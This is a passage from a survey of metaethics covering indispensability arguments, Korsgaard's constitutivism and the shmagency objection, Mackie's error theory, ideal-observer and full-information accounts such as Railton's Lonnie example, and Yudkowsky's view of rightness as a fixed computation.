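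The first premise is also open to doubt. McPherson and Plunkett imagine that Hallie has taken a drug that lets her believe whatever she chooses. A tone-deaf demon sings to her and threatens to torture every sentient being unless she believes that he sounds exactly like Ray Charles. She ought to form the belief, but nothing she has heard is evidence for it. So a belief can do good without being epistemically justified. McPherson and Plunkett argue that epistemic norms have the content they do because of some positive connection with truth, and that our needing a belief in order to deliberate does not supply that connection.

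The comparison with mathematics seems weakest here. If numbers are part of the correct explanation of something, then numbers exist. But even if nobody can deliberate without believing that her choice is free from prior causes, her choice might still have them. In *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, Alex Worsnip also concludes that someone can accept the argument for numbers and reject Enoch's. In *Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics* (2016), Enoch replies to critics of the comparison that his argument does not need Quine's holism, the doctrine that evidence confirms theories only as wholes, and that it is in some respects safer than the mathematical one.

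Enoch's argument may persuade only people who already accept some normative truths. *Robust Metanormative Realism*, a defence of his view, concedes that he begs the question against anyone who denies all normative facts, because he assumes that we are permitted to infer what a project requires, and that permission is itself normative. The argument may still help people who accept such permissions but had thought that only explanation could justify belief in a new kind of fact.

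### What anyone who acts must value

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who develops Kant's ethics, rejects the idea that reasons exist independently of us and that we discover them. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she tries to derive moral obligation from what acting for a reason involves. On her view, value comes from agents who value things, so morality depends on their attitudes. It still binds every agent, she argues, because nobody can act without the attitude it rests on.

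Korsgaard begins with the human ability to step back from desires. A person who wants to read a friend's diary can ask whether that desire is a reason to read it. She needs a principle to answer, and if she is free, the principle must be her own. Kant inferred the moral law from this. Korsgaard thinks the inference is too quick, because an egoist who always serves his own interests is also following a principle of his own.

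Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, sets out one version of the next stage in five steps:

1. You cannot act unless you can take some impulse to be a reason.
2. You cannot take an impulse to be a reason unless it fits a practical identity, a description under which you value yourself.
3. You cannot adopt any particular practical identity unless you also adopt humanity as one.
4. You cannot adopt humanity as a practical identity unless you value your humanity.
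5. So you must value your humanity if you are to be an agent.

Suppose a psychiatrist wants to tell a funny story about a patient but decides against it, because a psychiatrist doesn't do that. Her profession gives her a reason to keep quiet, but she could leave the profession, so why should living up to it matter to her? Korsgaard answers that she is a reflective animal and could not act at all without some conception of herself to live up to. If she treats any such conception as important, she must think it important that this need is met. "Humanity" here means the capacity to choose for reasons. A Pebblesorter that could step back from its urge to sort and ask whether to act on it would have humanity in this sense.

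Readers have objected that something can be a condition of all value without being valuable itself. We could not value anything without oxygen, for example. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, no longer relies on the general principle. She now says that to value a person is to treat the objects of that person's interests or choices as worth pursuing. When you pursue something only because it matters to you, you already treat yourself this way. She also argues that we must value other animals as ends in themselves, although only human beings can act on principles and so be morally good or bad.

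Even if we must value ourselves in order to act, we may have no value. Korsgaard compares value with colour. Someone who opened your skull could find out why you see colours but would not see the colours there, and value too is accessible only from the point of view of someone making a choice. She tells anyone who thinks that values are unreal to make a choice. Stern points out that the argument was never meant to show that humanity has value from the point of view of the universe, but a non-naturalist will think that it needed to show this.

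The argument so far shows only that I must value my own humanity. Consistency requires me to admit that your humanity gives you reasons, but those might not be reasons for me. In chess, I can see that my opponent has a reason to look for a way out of check without having a reason to help her find one. Korsgaard replies that reasons cannot be private, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that a language only one person could understand is impossible. Stern reports that critics have been unimpressed. John Skorupski, for example, objects that other people can understand an egoist's reasons without acting on them, so those reasons are not private in Wittgenstein's sense. Unless Korsgaard can answer this, a reflective Pebblesorter would have to value itself but would not have to save the drowning child.

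### Agents and shmagents

Enoch objects to every attempt to derive norms from the nature of agency. In a passage Ferrero quotes, Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who behaves much as agents do but lacks the aims that agency involves. If someone tells the shmagent that he cannot count as acting unless he values his humanity, or tries to make himself into a unified person, he asks why he should act, since he is content to perform "shmactions" instead. A chess player must follow the rules of chess to count as playing, but that gives her no reason to play. If agency is like chess, its standards bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and the standards cannot provide that reason.

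Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess. You can stop playing chess and consider whether to go on, but you must exercise agency to consider whether to go on being an agent. Someone deciding whether to commit suicide is looking for a good enough reason, and if she finds one she must still choose the means. A creature can be indifferent to agency, and people temporarily stop being agents whenever they fall asleep. But anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent, and intends to be guided by the answer, is already an agent.

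This is a good reply to the shmagent as Enoch first describes him. But an agent can raise the doubt on her own behalf, by asking why a standard should have authority over her merely because she cannot escape it. McPherson and Plunkett imagine creatures whose designer has doomed them to pursue worthless projects, and it is hard to believe that being stuck with such a project could justify anything. They report that Enoch found his own earlier argument open to the same challenge. He now rests his case on the claim that we cannot rationally give up deliberation, rather than on our inability to stop.

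Hille Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, doubts that we need a reason to be agents. A man may have had no reason to become a father and still have excellent reasons to feed his son. Similarly, being an agent might give us reasons even if we had none for becoming or remaining agents. Matthew Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), also concludes that philosophers have overestimated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the norms of agency get their authority.

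If these replies succeed, there could be norms that bind every agent, but it wouldn't follow that those norms are moral. Ferrero explicitly leaves that part of the project undefended. A Pebblesorter who cared about consistency, or about taking effective means to its ends, could still ignore the child.

### The case for error theory

John Mackie agreed with the non-naturalists about what moral claims mean. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argued that people who call an act wrong ordinarily mean that there is an objective demand not to do it, which holds whatever anyone wants. He then argued that there are no such demands, so the moral judgements that assert them are all false.

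Richard Joyce defends a similar position in *The Myth of Morality* (2001), using the example of Celadus, a man forced to fight as a gladiator. The rules of the arena forbid throwing sand in an opponent's eyes, but Celadus never agreed to them and will die unless he breaks them. According to the rules he "ought not" to throw sand, but he has no real reason to hold back. Joyce thinks we mean our moral claims to be more than the rules of an institution. We still condemn a murderer after learning that the murder suited his aims and that he cares nothing for our rules, and we imply that he had a reason to refrain anyway. But Joyce thinks that an agent's reasons depend on what that agent wants, or would want after good deliberation, so he concludes that the implication is false.

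Mackie's best-known argument is the argument from queerness. Objective values, he said, would be utterly different from anything else in the universe. Anyone who knew that something was good would know that they should pursue it and would feel moved to do so, as if "to-be-pursuedness" were built into the thing. We would need an equally unusual faculty to detect such values. (Evolutionary explanations of our moral beliefs make it even harder to explain how we could detect such values.) Mackie also asked how wrongness is connected to ordinary facts. People say that an act is wrong because it is cruel, and he could not see what in the world this "because" stood for.

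Most realists deny that knowing what one ought to do must motivate, since a person can know this and be too depressed to care. That reply doesn't address the question of authority. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) grants that it is easy to be a realist if normative properties are just properties like any others, but maintains that many realists have wanted something more, and that this "elusive extra" is what troubled Mackie. It adds that someone may know the facts about what she ought to do and still have to decide what to do.

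In *The Normative Web* (2007), Cuneo answers arguments like Mackie's by comparing moral norms with norms of belief. Someone who has seen overwhelming evidence that the Earth is billions of years old ought to believe it, even if he would rather not. This requirement appears to be categorical too. So if categorical requirements are too strange to exist, there are no reasons to believe anything, including error theory. Cuneo thinks there plainly are reasons for belief, and infers that there are moral facts as well.

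An error theorist can accept that there are no categorical reasons for belief. Error theory could still be true, since a theory can be true even if nobody has a reason to believe it. But this position has a serious drawback, because the error theorist can no longer tell opponents that they ought to change their minds. Alternatively, the error theorist can accept norms of belief and reject moral ones. Hallie's case shows that the two kinds of norm can be separated, and the connection with truth seems to explain what norms of belief require, while morality has no obvious counterpart to this explanation. But the connection does not explain why someone who doesn't care about truth ought to follow the evidence. McPherson and Plunkett themselves think that indifference to evidence looks like a genuine flaw, unlike indifference to chess. Anyone who agrees already believes in one kind of authority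 that does not depend on what people want, and so needs a better objection to moral authority than its strangeness.

Mackie's other main argument is from disagreement. Moral codes differ greatly between societies. Scientists also disagree, but usually because their evidence is inadequate. Mackie thought moral disagreement reflects different ways of life. He suggested that people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than living that way because they first perceived that monogamy was right.

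One reply is that societies share basic principles and apply them in different circumstances. Mackie answered that people often judge particular acts without deriving the judgement from any principle. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, points out that realists claim only that some moral truths are objective. Disagreement about monogamy could therefore show that there is no objective truth about it without casting doubt on the objective wrongness of humiliating people. Philosophers also disagree about error theory, but error theorists do not conclude that there is no fact about whether it is true. The variety of moral codes is better evidence that many people are wrong, as Sinhababu thinks, than that there are no moral facts. It supports Mackie's view mainly if his explanation of our moral beliefs is the best one and applies to all of them.

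### What Chappell and Yudkowsky require of morality

In the 2011 discussion on LessWrong, Chappell advised readers who found non-natural facts "spooky" to prefer Mackie's error theory to Yudkowsky's view that "right" stands for a fixed standard that human minds happen to embody. Another participant had argued that no theory could be as objective as Chappell wanted, because information about morality exists only in minds such as ours. Chappell answered that this was no reason to favour Yudkowsky's view over error theory, because if nothing could have the authority that morality requires, the natural conclusion is that there is no morality.

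Chappell, Mackie and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a moral truth must give every rational agent a reason to comply, whatever that agent's own values are. Chappell and Mackie both say it must, but Chappell thinks some truths do this and Mackie thinks none do. On Yudkowsky's account, saving the child can be right even if a Pebblesorter that understood this would have no reason, by its own standards, to save the child. All three could agree that human values favour saving the child and still disagree about whether that is enough to make it right.

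One participant replied to Chappell that universal authority is a property we would like morality to have, but that morality could survive without it. People sometimes keep a word after giving up a belief that had seemed essential to it. Physicists learned from Einstein that whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on the observer's motion, and they went on calling events simultaneous. But when people stopped believing in magical powers, they concluded that there had never been any witches, not that witches were ordinary women. Whether "wrong" is more like "simultaneous" or more like "witch" depends on what speakers would say if they became convinced that a murderer had no reason to refrain. Joyce expects them to feel that they had been mistaken in calling the murder wrong. But many people would probably still call it wrong, meaning that it was a terrible thing to do to someone.

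## Moral facts as what we would want under ideal conditions

The American philosopher David Lewis thought that error theorists were right, strictly speaking, because nothing fully lives up to what people expect of a value. But a word can still refer to whatever fits it best, even imperfectly, as happened with "simultaneous". *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) proposes that "value" refers in this way to the things we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions.

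Other American philosophers had already proposed theories of this kind. Each theory has the form of a biconditional, a claim that one thing holds if and only if another does:

- Roderick Firth (1952): an act is right if and only if any ideal observer would approve of it.
- Richard Brandt (1979): a desire is rational if and only if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to all the relevant information.
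- Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*: something is good for a person if and only if a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to seek it.
- Lewis: a thing is a value if and only if people like us would tend to value it when conditions were ideal.

Firth's observer is an imaginary being. According to an online summary from the Swiss university EPFL, it knows every non-moral fact and is omnipercipient, which means roughly that it can picture all those facts vividly at once. It is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth left moral facts out of its knowledge because it would be circular to define right acts as those approved by someone who already knows which acts are right. According to Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Firth thought that any plausible account of such an observer would be "a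 partial description of God".

Brandt started from the desires of actual people. Suppose a man has avoided dogs since one bit him when he was four. If his aversion would fade once he thought often and vividly about how rarely dogs bite, Brandt would call it irrational. He built his account of wrongness on this idea. Roughly, an act is wrong if and only if it would violate the moral code that fully rational people would support for a society in which they expected to spend their lives.

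Lewis held that to value something is to want to want it. An addict who wishes he had no desire for a drug wants the drug but does not value it. Lewis used "ideal conditions" to mean imagining the thing as fully and vividly as possible, and "we" to mean the speaker and people with similar dispositions. His theory is about value in general. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), the symposium that included Lewis's paper, explains that a theory of rightness would have to draw on a theory of value like this one.

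### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton illustrates his theory with the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable abroad. Lonnie is homesick, has an upset stomach, and craves a glass of milk because it is familiar. He is also dehydrated, though he can't tell this from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse.

Lonnie-Plus is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and with no faults in his reasoning. He knows that plenty of clear fluids would soon settle Lonnie's stomach and would help with his homesickness, and he knows how little Lonnie would enjoy drinking them. If Lonnie-Plus were about to take Lonnie's place, he would want to find himself wanting clear fluids rather than milk, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

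Railton does not ask what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus may need different things. For example, Lonnie would benefit from more information, but Lonnie-Plus already has all of it.

Railton thinks Lonnie-Plus would choose the fluids because they are good for Lonnie, rather than the other way round. He compares this to radioactive decay. Suppose an ideally informed physicist would put the chance of a certain rate of decay in a piece of uranium at one in five. The laws of physics and the state of the uranium, rather than her estimate, make the chance one in five, and they also explain her estimate. Similarly, facts about Lonnie's body, his tastes and the available drinks make it true that clear fluids are good for him, and Lonnie-Plus forms his preference in response to those facts.

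A person's good can also explain what happens to him, which matters because Harman had doubted that moral facts explain anything. Tad, another traveller in the same condition, wants clear fluids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie remains listless. Railton says that Tad does better because his wants match his interests. Tad's belief that they matched wouldn't be enough to explain the difference, since Lonnie could have been just as confident about the milk. Lonnie might learn what is good for him by accident. After the milk makes him feel worse, he buys lukewarm 7-Up because he recognises the sign, and by the next morning he has recovered. After several such trips he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, though he may never find out why they help.

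The example is easy, however, because Lonnie already wants his stomach to settle. He is only wrong about the means, and a theory based entirely on his actual wants could also imply that he should avoid the milk. It is harder to say how full information would affect what people want for its own sake. Railton accepts that some people may, by their nature, need repulsive things to flourish. He thinks it might be wishful thinking to insist that cruel ends could never be part of anyone's good, so he prefers to say that they are morally bad.

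### From one person's good to what is right

So far this is a theory of what is good for a particular person, which even a moral sceptic could accept. To reach morality, Railton observes that we make moral judgements mainly when the interests of several people are at stake, and that we don't automatically side with the strongest. He therefore identifies moral rightness with what is rational from a "social point of view". In outline:

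1. What is good for each person is what that person's fully informed self would want him or her to seek.
2. The social point of view counts the interests of everyone affected equally.
3. Being rational means pursuing an end efficiently.
4. So an act or practice is right to the extent that it efficiently promotes the good of everyone affected, counted equally.

The second step requires comparing one person's interests with another's. Railton proposes that we imagine being each person in turn and ask which interest would matter more to us. He assumes that fully informed people would give fairly stable answers. A human judge who imagined being the drowning child, and then the Pebblesorter with an unfinished heap of 13, would presumably say the child's life mattered more. But a Pebblesorter judge might disagree. Railton describes his moral point of view as impartial but human, so he does not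 claim the method would work between species.

Rightness in this sense can have effects. Railton compares it to the "ought" in explaining that a roof fell in because, with so much snow, the rafters ought to have been thicker. A society that disregards the interests of one group builds up potential for unrest, even if everyone in it believes it is just. The group's members may become alienated, and authority may weaken, well before anyone concludes that the arrangement is unfair. If the group's members revolt or win the vote, the society's rules may come to give their interests more weight. Railton doesn't think this process guarantees progress, since plantation slavery appeared late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

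This is evidence that neglected interests can cause unrest, but unrest also depends on whether people can organise. Children and future generations cannot rebel, and Railton acknowledges that he needs a different explanation of why anyone protects them. The history also doesn't show that rightness consists in counting everyone equally. Railton offers that as a definition, to be judged by how well it serves the purposes we use moral words for. He admits that people can still ask whether what is rational from the social point of view is right.

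### How objective these facts are

On all four theories, people can be wrong about what is good or right, as Lonnie is about the milk. The theories differ more over whether the facts depend on anyone's attitudes.

Lewis calls his theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes. Firth's ideal observer need not exist, just as a lump of sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Even if there had never been any minds, it could still have been true that an ideal observer would disapprove of torture. But this fact is about the disapproval of an idealised mind, so it is not attitude-independent.

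Railton describes moral properties as "objective, though relational". He says that human value exists only because human beings do, but that facts about human beings are as objective as facts about stones. A teacher of his once remarked that moral realism was the question of whether the universe cares what we do, and Railton answers that moral facts can be objective even if it does not.

Railton's facts are not clearly attitude-independent, though. Water is good for Lonnie because of his body, not because of Lonnie-Plus's preference. But Railton also describes a student who plans to become a mathematician, takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy, and finds that philosophy suits him better. Philosophy is good for this student largely because of how he is disposed to respond to it, so what is good for him depends partly on his dispositions to like and dislike things, even though his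 present opinions don't settle it.

Firth's theory is meant to give the same answers for everyone. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that the theory can therefore allow for genuine moral disagreement, because both parties are talking about the same observer's reactions. This works only if all ideal observers react alike. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, says that theories of this type repeatedly face the problem of what to say when reactions fail to converge. Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe quotes, suggests an intermediate view for cases where ideal observers agree about some moral issues but not others. There would also be some doubt about what "normal" means. A Pebblesorter could describe an equally informed and impartial observer who was otherwise a normal Pebblesorter, and that observer might approve of different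 things.

Lewis worries about a similar dependence. He says his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed. One way to avoid the implication is to tie the word "value" to the dispositions we actually have, much as Yudkowsky does with "right". Lewis does not find this reassuring, because we might have been disposed to value seasickness, and we would then have called it a value as confidently as we now call friendship one.

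The theories also differ over motivation. Lewis builds a connection with motivation into the concept of value. Railton thinks that a person who knows what is right may have no reason to do it. He imagines a knave who agrees that his own attitude is unjust and asks, "But what is that to me?" The knave understands justice, and even uses the concept to work out whom he can cheat. Railton compares moral requirements to those of logic. Someone may have two contradictory beliefs about a half-forgotten acquaintance and no good reason to spend months hunting for the contradiction. The beliefs still violate the requirements of logic, just as the knave still violates those of morality.

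### Whether one person could compare every life

It seems that you can't know which of two lives would be better for you without knowing what each is like to live. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued that nobody could know this about all the lives open to them. Part of what it is like to grow up in an Amish community may be not knowing what the outside world offers, and an adviser can't have that experience while knowing everything. Perhaps the adviser could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But someone who remembers a hundred other lives may be unable to see the Amish life as a person who has lived only that life would.

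Connie Rosati pressed the point further in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), arguing that how we experience a life depends on our character as well as on what we know. A shy person and a gregarious person can experience the same party quite differently, and nobody can have both temperaments at once. Rosati doubted that a being who could appreciate every possible life would have a single point of view. Even if it did, I might reasonably wonder why its wishes should have authority over me.

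Railton has a partial answer. We often know how someone's wants would change if he learned one more fact. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would stop wanting to act on his craving. Full information might be the end of a long series of such changes. If several options turned out equally appealing at the end, they would be equally good for him. This answer seems adequate for choosing a drink, and perhaps for choosing between two jobs. It is less convincing for decisions such as whether to have children or enter a monastery, since these can change what a person cares about.

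Railton's answer also works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter. Suppose a woman is thinking of becoming a nun. If she first meets nuns who have found peace in the convent, she may join, and later think that those who left in despair had lost their faith. If she meets the unhappy ones first, she may stay away and think that the contented ones are deceiving themselves. She hears the same stories in both cases but ends up wanting different things. David Velleman raised a related problem for Brandt: the same fact can move us differently as a statistic and as a photograph, and we can't tell which to use from the instruction to consider it "vividly".

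Railton acknowledges that it is "a big 'if'" whether order matters in the end. He points out that people whose beliefs become more alike tend to want more similar things, which suggests that a complete set of beliefs might settle what someone wants. But shared desires may instead produce shared beliefs, since people who want the same things often read the same books and spend time together. A defender could instead count something as good for a person only if she would want it whatever order she learned the facts in. There might then be no answer about whether the woman should enter the convent.

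Ben-Moshe avoids some of these problems by expecting less of the observer. He draws on Adam Smith, who thought that we learn to judge ourselves by seeing how other people react to us. We then notice that actual bystanders are often misinformed or have something to gain, so we imagine one who is well informed and fair. Ordinary people can get closer to this standpoint without knowing everything. At first, the imagined spectator may share the prejudices of its society. A slaveholder might try to consider "everyone concerned" and think only of other slaveholders. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a second stage, in which the spectator takes the standpoint of any human being and counts the slaves as well. The resulting standard is easier to apply, but it relies on impartiality between all people, which a critic could ask him to justify.

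### Why idealise at all?

We trust measurements made in good light because the light helps us see how long something already is. A realist can likewise justify consulting people who are calm and well informed, since they are more likely to notice what is valuable. Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), argues that this explanation isn't available to someone who thinks that wanting a thing makes it valuable, because on that view there is no prior value for better-informed people to detect. Someone who holds that view needs another reason why the wants of Lonnie-Plus, the better-informed Lonnie, should count for more than Lonnie's own. One could reply that otherwise the theory would imply that Lonnie should drink milk, but that sounds like adjusting the theory to get the right answers without explaining why they are right.

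Sobel answered in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that idealisation ensures that our desires are for things as they really are. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink what is in a glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. In a clear sense, he doesn't want to drink it. If his wants determine what is good for him, it is natural to look at what he would want if he knew the glass held petrol.

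This is a good reason to correct false beliefs, and it doesn't assume any value apart from what the man wants. It is not much of a reason to make him calm, consistent or impartial, since an angry man may know exactly what revenge would be like and still want it. Firth's observer and Railton's decision to count everyone's interests equally therefore need further defence.

Railton still faces Enoch's question, even though he denies that the preferences of Lonnie-Plus make the fluids good. On his view, those preferences respond to facts about Lonnie. But most facts about Lonnie, such as the length of his left foot, don't make anything good for him. Railton picks out the relevant ones as those that would lead Lonnie-Plus to want something on Lonnie's behalf, so he has to explain why responses under Lonnie-Plus's conditions are the ones that matter.

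There are also many ways to improve a person. The ideal version might reflect for a year or a thousand years, alone or with friends, and might become more intelligent or more compassionate. Carlsmith argues that choosing among these procedures is itself an evaluative decision. An idealised self can't make it for us, because we would first have to choose which idealised self to ask. Yudkowsky's CEV, which would rely on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, involves the same kind of choice. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith concludes that we can't go on forever trying to approximate our idealised selves, and that at some point, often now, we have to decide what kind of people to be.

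In another essay, Carlsmith compares ethics to making a map. If the correct map is whatever map we would draw after thinking for a very long time, then nothing outside our thinking can show that it has gone wrong. We could end up concluding that we should make as many bricks as possible, and that conclusion would then be true.

One could reply that reasonable procedures will often agree. It is hard to think of one on which Lonnie should drink the milk. Where they disagree, there may be no fact about what is good for the person. Or we could let people choose the procedure by their present standards, since most of us already trust our calm judgements more than our angry ones. But people's present standards differ, and some are bad. A fanatic might regard only prayer as an improvement, and the procedure he chose would then make him more fanatical.

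### The coherent torturer and the man who ignored Tuesdays

Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has made no mistake of fact or logic, and his wants are fully consistent with one another. More information would make him better at torture without changing what he wants.

Caligula is more troublesome for some theories in the family than for others. Firth could say that a disinterested and otherwise normal observer would condemn him. On Lewis's view, he is probably not one of "us". For Railton, torture might be part of Caligula's own good, but it is still wrong because the victims' interests count as much as his. Harman had said that it was odd to judge that Hitler morally ought not to have killed millions of people, but not odd to call him evil. Railton finds it much odder to call Hitler evil and deny that he ought to have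 acted differently.

Caligula causes the most trouble for the view that an agent's reasons depend only on what that agent would want after idealisation. If that view is correct, he seems to have every reason to torture people and none to stop. (Michael Smith tried to avoid such results by arguing that fully rational agents would converge in what they want.)

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care what he will feel on any future Tuesday. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain on that day as much as anyone. He would still choose an operation that causes agony next Tuesday over one that causes much milder pain next Wednesday. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays and knows exactly how much the operation will hurt. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational. Counting everyone's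 interests equally can't explain what is wrong with it, because the man harms only himself.

Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Sharon Street defended him in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from his own values, and she accepts that coherent agents like this man would have the reasons their values imply. But she argues that such examples seem absurd partly because they are so brief, and we fill the gaps with ordinary human psychology.

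At midnight on Monday, Parfit's man would go from not minding the coming operation to being desperate to cancel it. He could have predicted this, so on Monday he may need to arrange for someone to hold him down. If we imagine him as otherwise like us, he seems to be in conflict with himself, which might be why we think he is making a mistake. But if we imagine that such changes are normal for him and cause no conflict, he becomes so unfamiliar that we may be less sure what he has reason to do.

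Caligula's case is similar. A human emperor would want company and admiration, and would probably fear being hated, so we suspect his cruelty conflicts with something else he cares about. A being with no such concerns would be more like an alien predator. We could hate it and fight it without supposing it had overlooked a reason to be kind.

Street's argument is more persuasive about Caligula than about Parfit's example of future Tuesday indifference. It is easy to believe that a completely alien creature has no reason of its own to care about us. But Parfit's man will be in agony on Tuesday and will desperately want it to stop. Many people will still think this gives him a reason to choose Wednesday, however carefully we describe his psychology on Monday.

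## Yudkowsky's account of rightness as a fixed computation

Lewis worried that if value depends on what we are disposed to value, seasickness would have been valuable had we been disposed to value it. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid results like this without claiming that morality comes from outside human beings. He proposed that "right" stands for one particular way of evaluating situations. Human brains carry out the evaluation, but they evaluate the situation, not their own wishes.

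Yudkowsky set out this view in *The Meaning of Right* (July 2008), near the end of a long series of blog posts. He started by asking how a brain comes to label some things as right. That is a question for cognitive science, but he hoped that answering it would make the moral question easier.

### How "should" flows backwards

A train is heading towards a child strapped to the tracks, and flipping a switch will stop the train. If you should flip the switch, and pulling a string flips it, then other things being equal you should pull the string. If pressing a button pulls the string, you should press the button. Yudkowsky describes this as value flowing backwards, from outcomes to the acts that cause them. He thinks this also happens in duty-based moralities, since anyone obliged to save the child is obliged to press the button.

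When Yudkowsky was younger and doubted everything about morality, he could imagine that human life had no value. But it never occurred to him that a child should be saved but nobody should do anything that would save her. He now takes this to show that even a thorough sceptic knows something about what "should" means. Similarly, a sceptic who denies that morality means doing whatever Emperor Ming says must have some standard for rejecting that rule.

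Backward flow can explain why one thing is right only by assuming that something else is right. If you should press the button so that the child lives, we can still ask why she should live. Someone might answer that she could grow up to be a useful trading partner, but we could then ask why that matters. A mugger can use the same reasoning to say that you should hand over your wallet because he would then have your money, and he should have it. A general rule that all children should live would cover this child, but the rule would need a source too.

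Yudkowsky then considers how a machine might use such a label. A simple planning program searches forward from its possible actions and labels the situations it could reach. It also searches backward from its goal and gives a second label to everything that leads there. When the two searches meet, the program has a plan. If its goal is that the child lives, the second label means "leads to the child living", whatever name the programmer gave it.

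Suppose jumping in the air would save the child. The effect of jumping is an empirical fact, but given that effect, it is a logical fact that this search procedure would label jumping as leading to the child's survival. This remains true even if the machine never jumps and saves her by stomping its left foot instead. Yudkowsky thinks our sense that we should do something is how a far more complicated procedure of this kind feels from the inside.

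### Real without being a separate ingredient

Yudkowsky answers the worry that this makes rightness an illusion by imagining a person whose brain automatically registers the remainder when the number of objects in a group is divided by 5. A group of 17 looks to her like a pair, because 17 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. She may know no arithmetic and have a word for each of the five ways a group can look.

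She is mistaken if she thinks this look is an extra physical property of the group, like an electric charge. But she is correct that the 17 objects have the same look as a pair, and she would be wrong to say they look like a group of three. She could also discover general truths, such as that every group that leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 10 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

Rightness could be something we compute about a situation, and claims about it could be true even though no physicist will ever detect it. Yudkowsky says that some people look for a moral label on things, find none, and conclude that nothing matters. In his view, they are treating a missing label as a label marked "zero".

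The example shows that a computed property can be real, but it doesn't show which computation "right" stands for. The 17 objects also leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and that fact is just as real. A heap's primality is also a computed property, so a Pebblesorter could use the same argument.

### A function nobody can write down

For the child-saving machine, we can replace "should" with "leads to the child living". For human beings, Yudkowsky says, the replacement would be an enormous sentence covering whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether justice has been served, and much more. We can call this function F.

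The fixed computation F includes both what a person currently wants and the moral arguments that would change his mind if he heard them. A man who now accepts slavery might reject it after hearing the case against it, so his present values only approximate what F approves. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only as far as extrapolating a person's values in this way is coherent.

Nobody can write F down, because it is too large and we have no direct access to how our brains compute it, but we use it whenever we judge an act. Yudkowsky distinguishes using a moral intuition from mentioning one. Someone uses his intuitions when he argues that an interracial marriage between consenting adults hurts nobody, but only mentions one when he says that such marriages disgust him and that this settles the matter. F contains no rule that every intuition is correct, and some parts of it can override others.

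The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a much shorter summary, in which "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (August 2008), using the example of two calculators. When you press 2, + and 3, the first is meant to calculate 2 + 3, while the second is meant to calculate what it will itself display. If the second displays 9, then 9 is the correct answer for that calculator.

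Yudkowsky thinks we are like the first calculator. When we ask what we should do, we are asking how to keep people from getting hurt, not what we will decide. Ord's formula allows an ill-informed person to be wrong, but whatever the fully informed person attempted would be right by definition.

The essay's other example is a machine built to do what its programmer wants. It scores a world with 20 units of something he weakly wants at 20, and a world with 30 units of something he strongly wants at 60. The machine could therefore get a high score by making him strongly want iron atoms and then supplying them. Before the change, he would regard this as a disaster, because his standard for a good future is not simply that he gets whatever he wants at the time.

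In the discussion that followed, Ord asked whether "should" refers to one's own pleasure or everyone's when used by Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky answered that Mary's question about what she should do includes both her present aim and how she would respond to arguments. He thought that "should" ordinarily refers to the extrapolated version of her question, which might well be about everyone's pleasure.

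That is close to what Ord had suggested, but Yudkowsky still differs in not accepting every process that would change Mary's mind. He thinks learning a fact can improve her values, but a drug that altered them would not, because a drug is not an argument. He acknowledges that judgements about which processes to accept are also moral judgements, so we have to use F to decide how to extrapolate F.

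Ord then asked about a case where Mary's original values would approve of one change, and her new values would approve of a second, but her original values would reject the final result. Yudkowsky accepted that hearing arguments in different orders might lead a person to different values, and that any choice of procedure is open to moral challenge. He also said that we cannot define the extrapolation as whatever the extrapolation says it should be, because that definition either never finishes or allows any answer.

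Yudkowsky may not have identified a single function. He fixes a starting point, but several functions may fit it until someone specifies which changes count and in what order. Theories based on ideal advisers have the same problem.

### The pill

Suppose someone slips a man a pill that makes him want to kill people. Nobody has actually taken this pill; we are only describing a possible situation. Would it be right for the man to kill? Consider three formulas:

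1. An act is right if and only if the agent wants to do it in the situation described.
2. An act is right if and only if it fits what we actually want, whatever anyone wants in the situation described.
3. An act is right if and only if it satisfies F.

Under the first formula, killing is right because the drugged man wants to kill. This formula implies that we could make any act right by giving someone the appropriate drug.

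The second formula uses our wants instead, and we haven't taken the pill. Philosophers call this rigidification. "The tallest person in the world" would have referred to someone else if someone else had grown taller, but "the person who is actually the tallest" refers to the same person even when we imagine others outgrowing her. Adding "actually" to "what we want" likewise keeps our present wants as the standard when we describe people who want something different.

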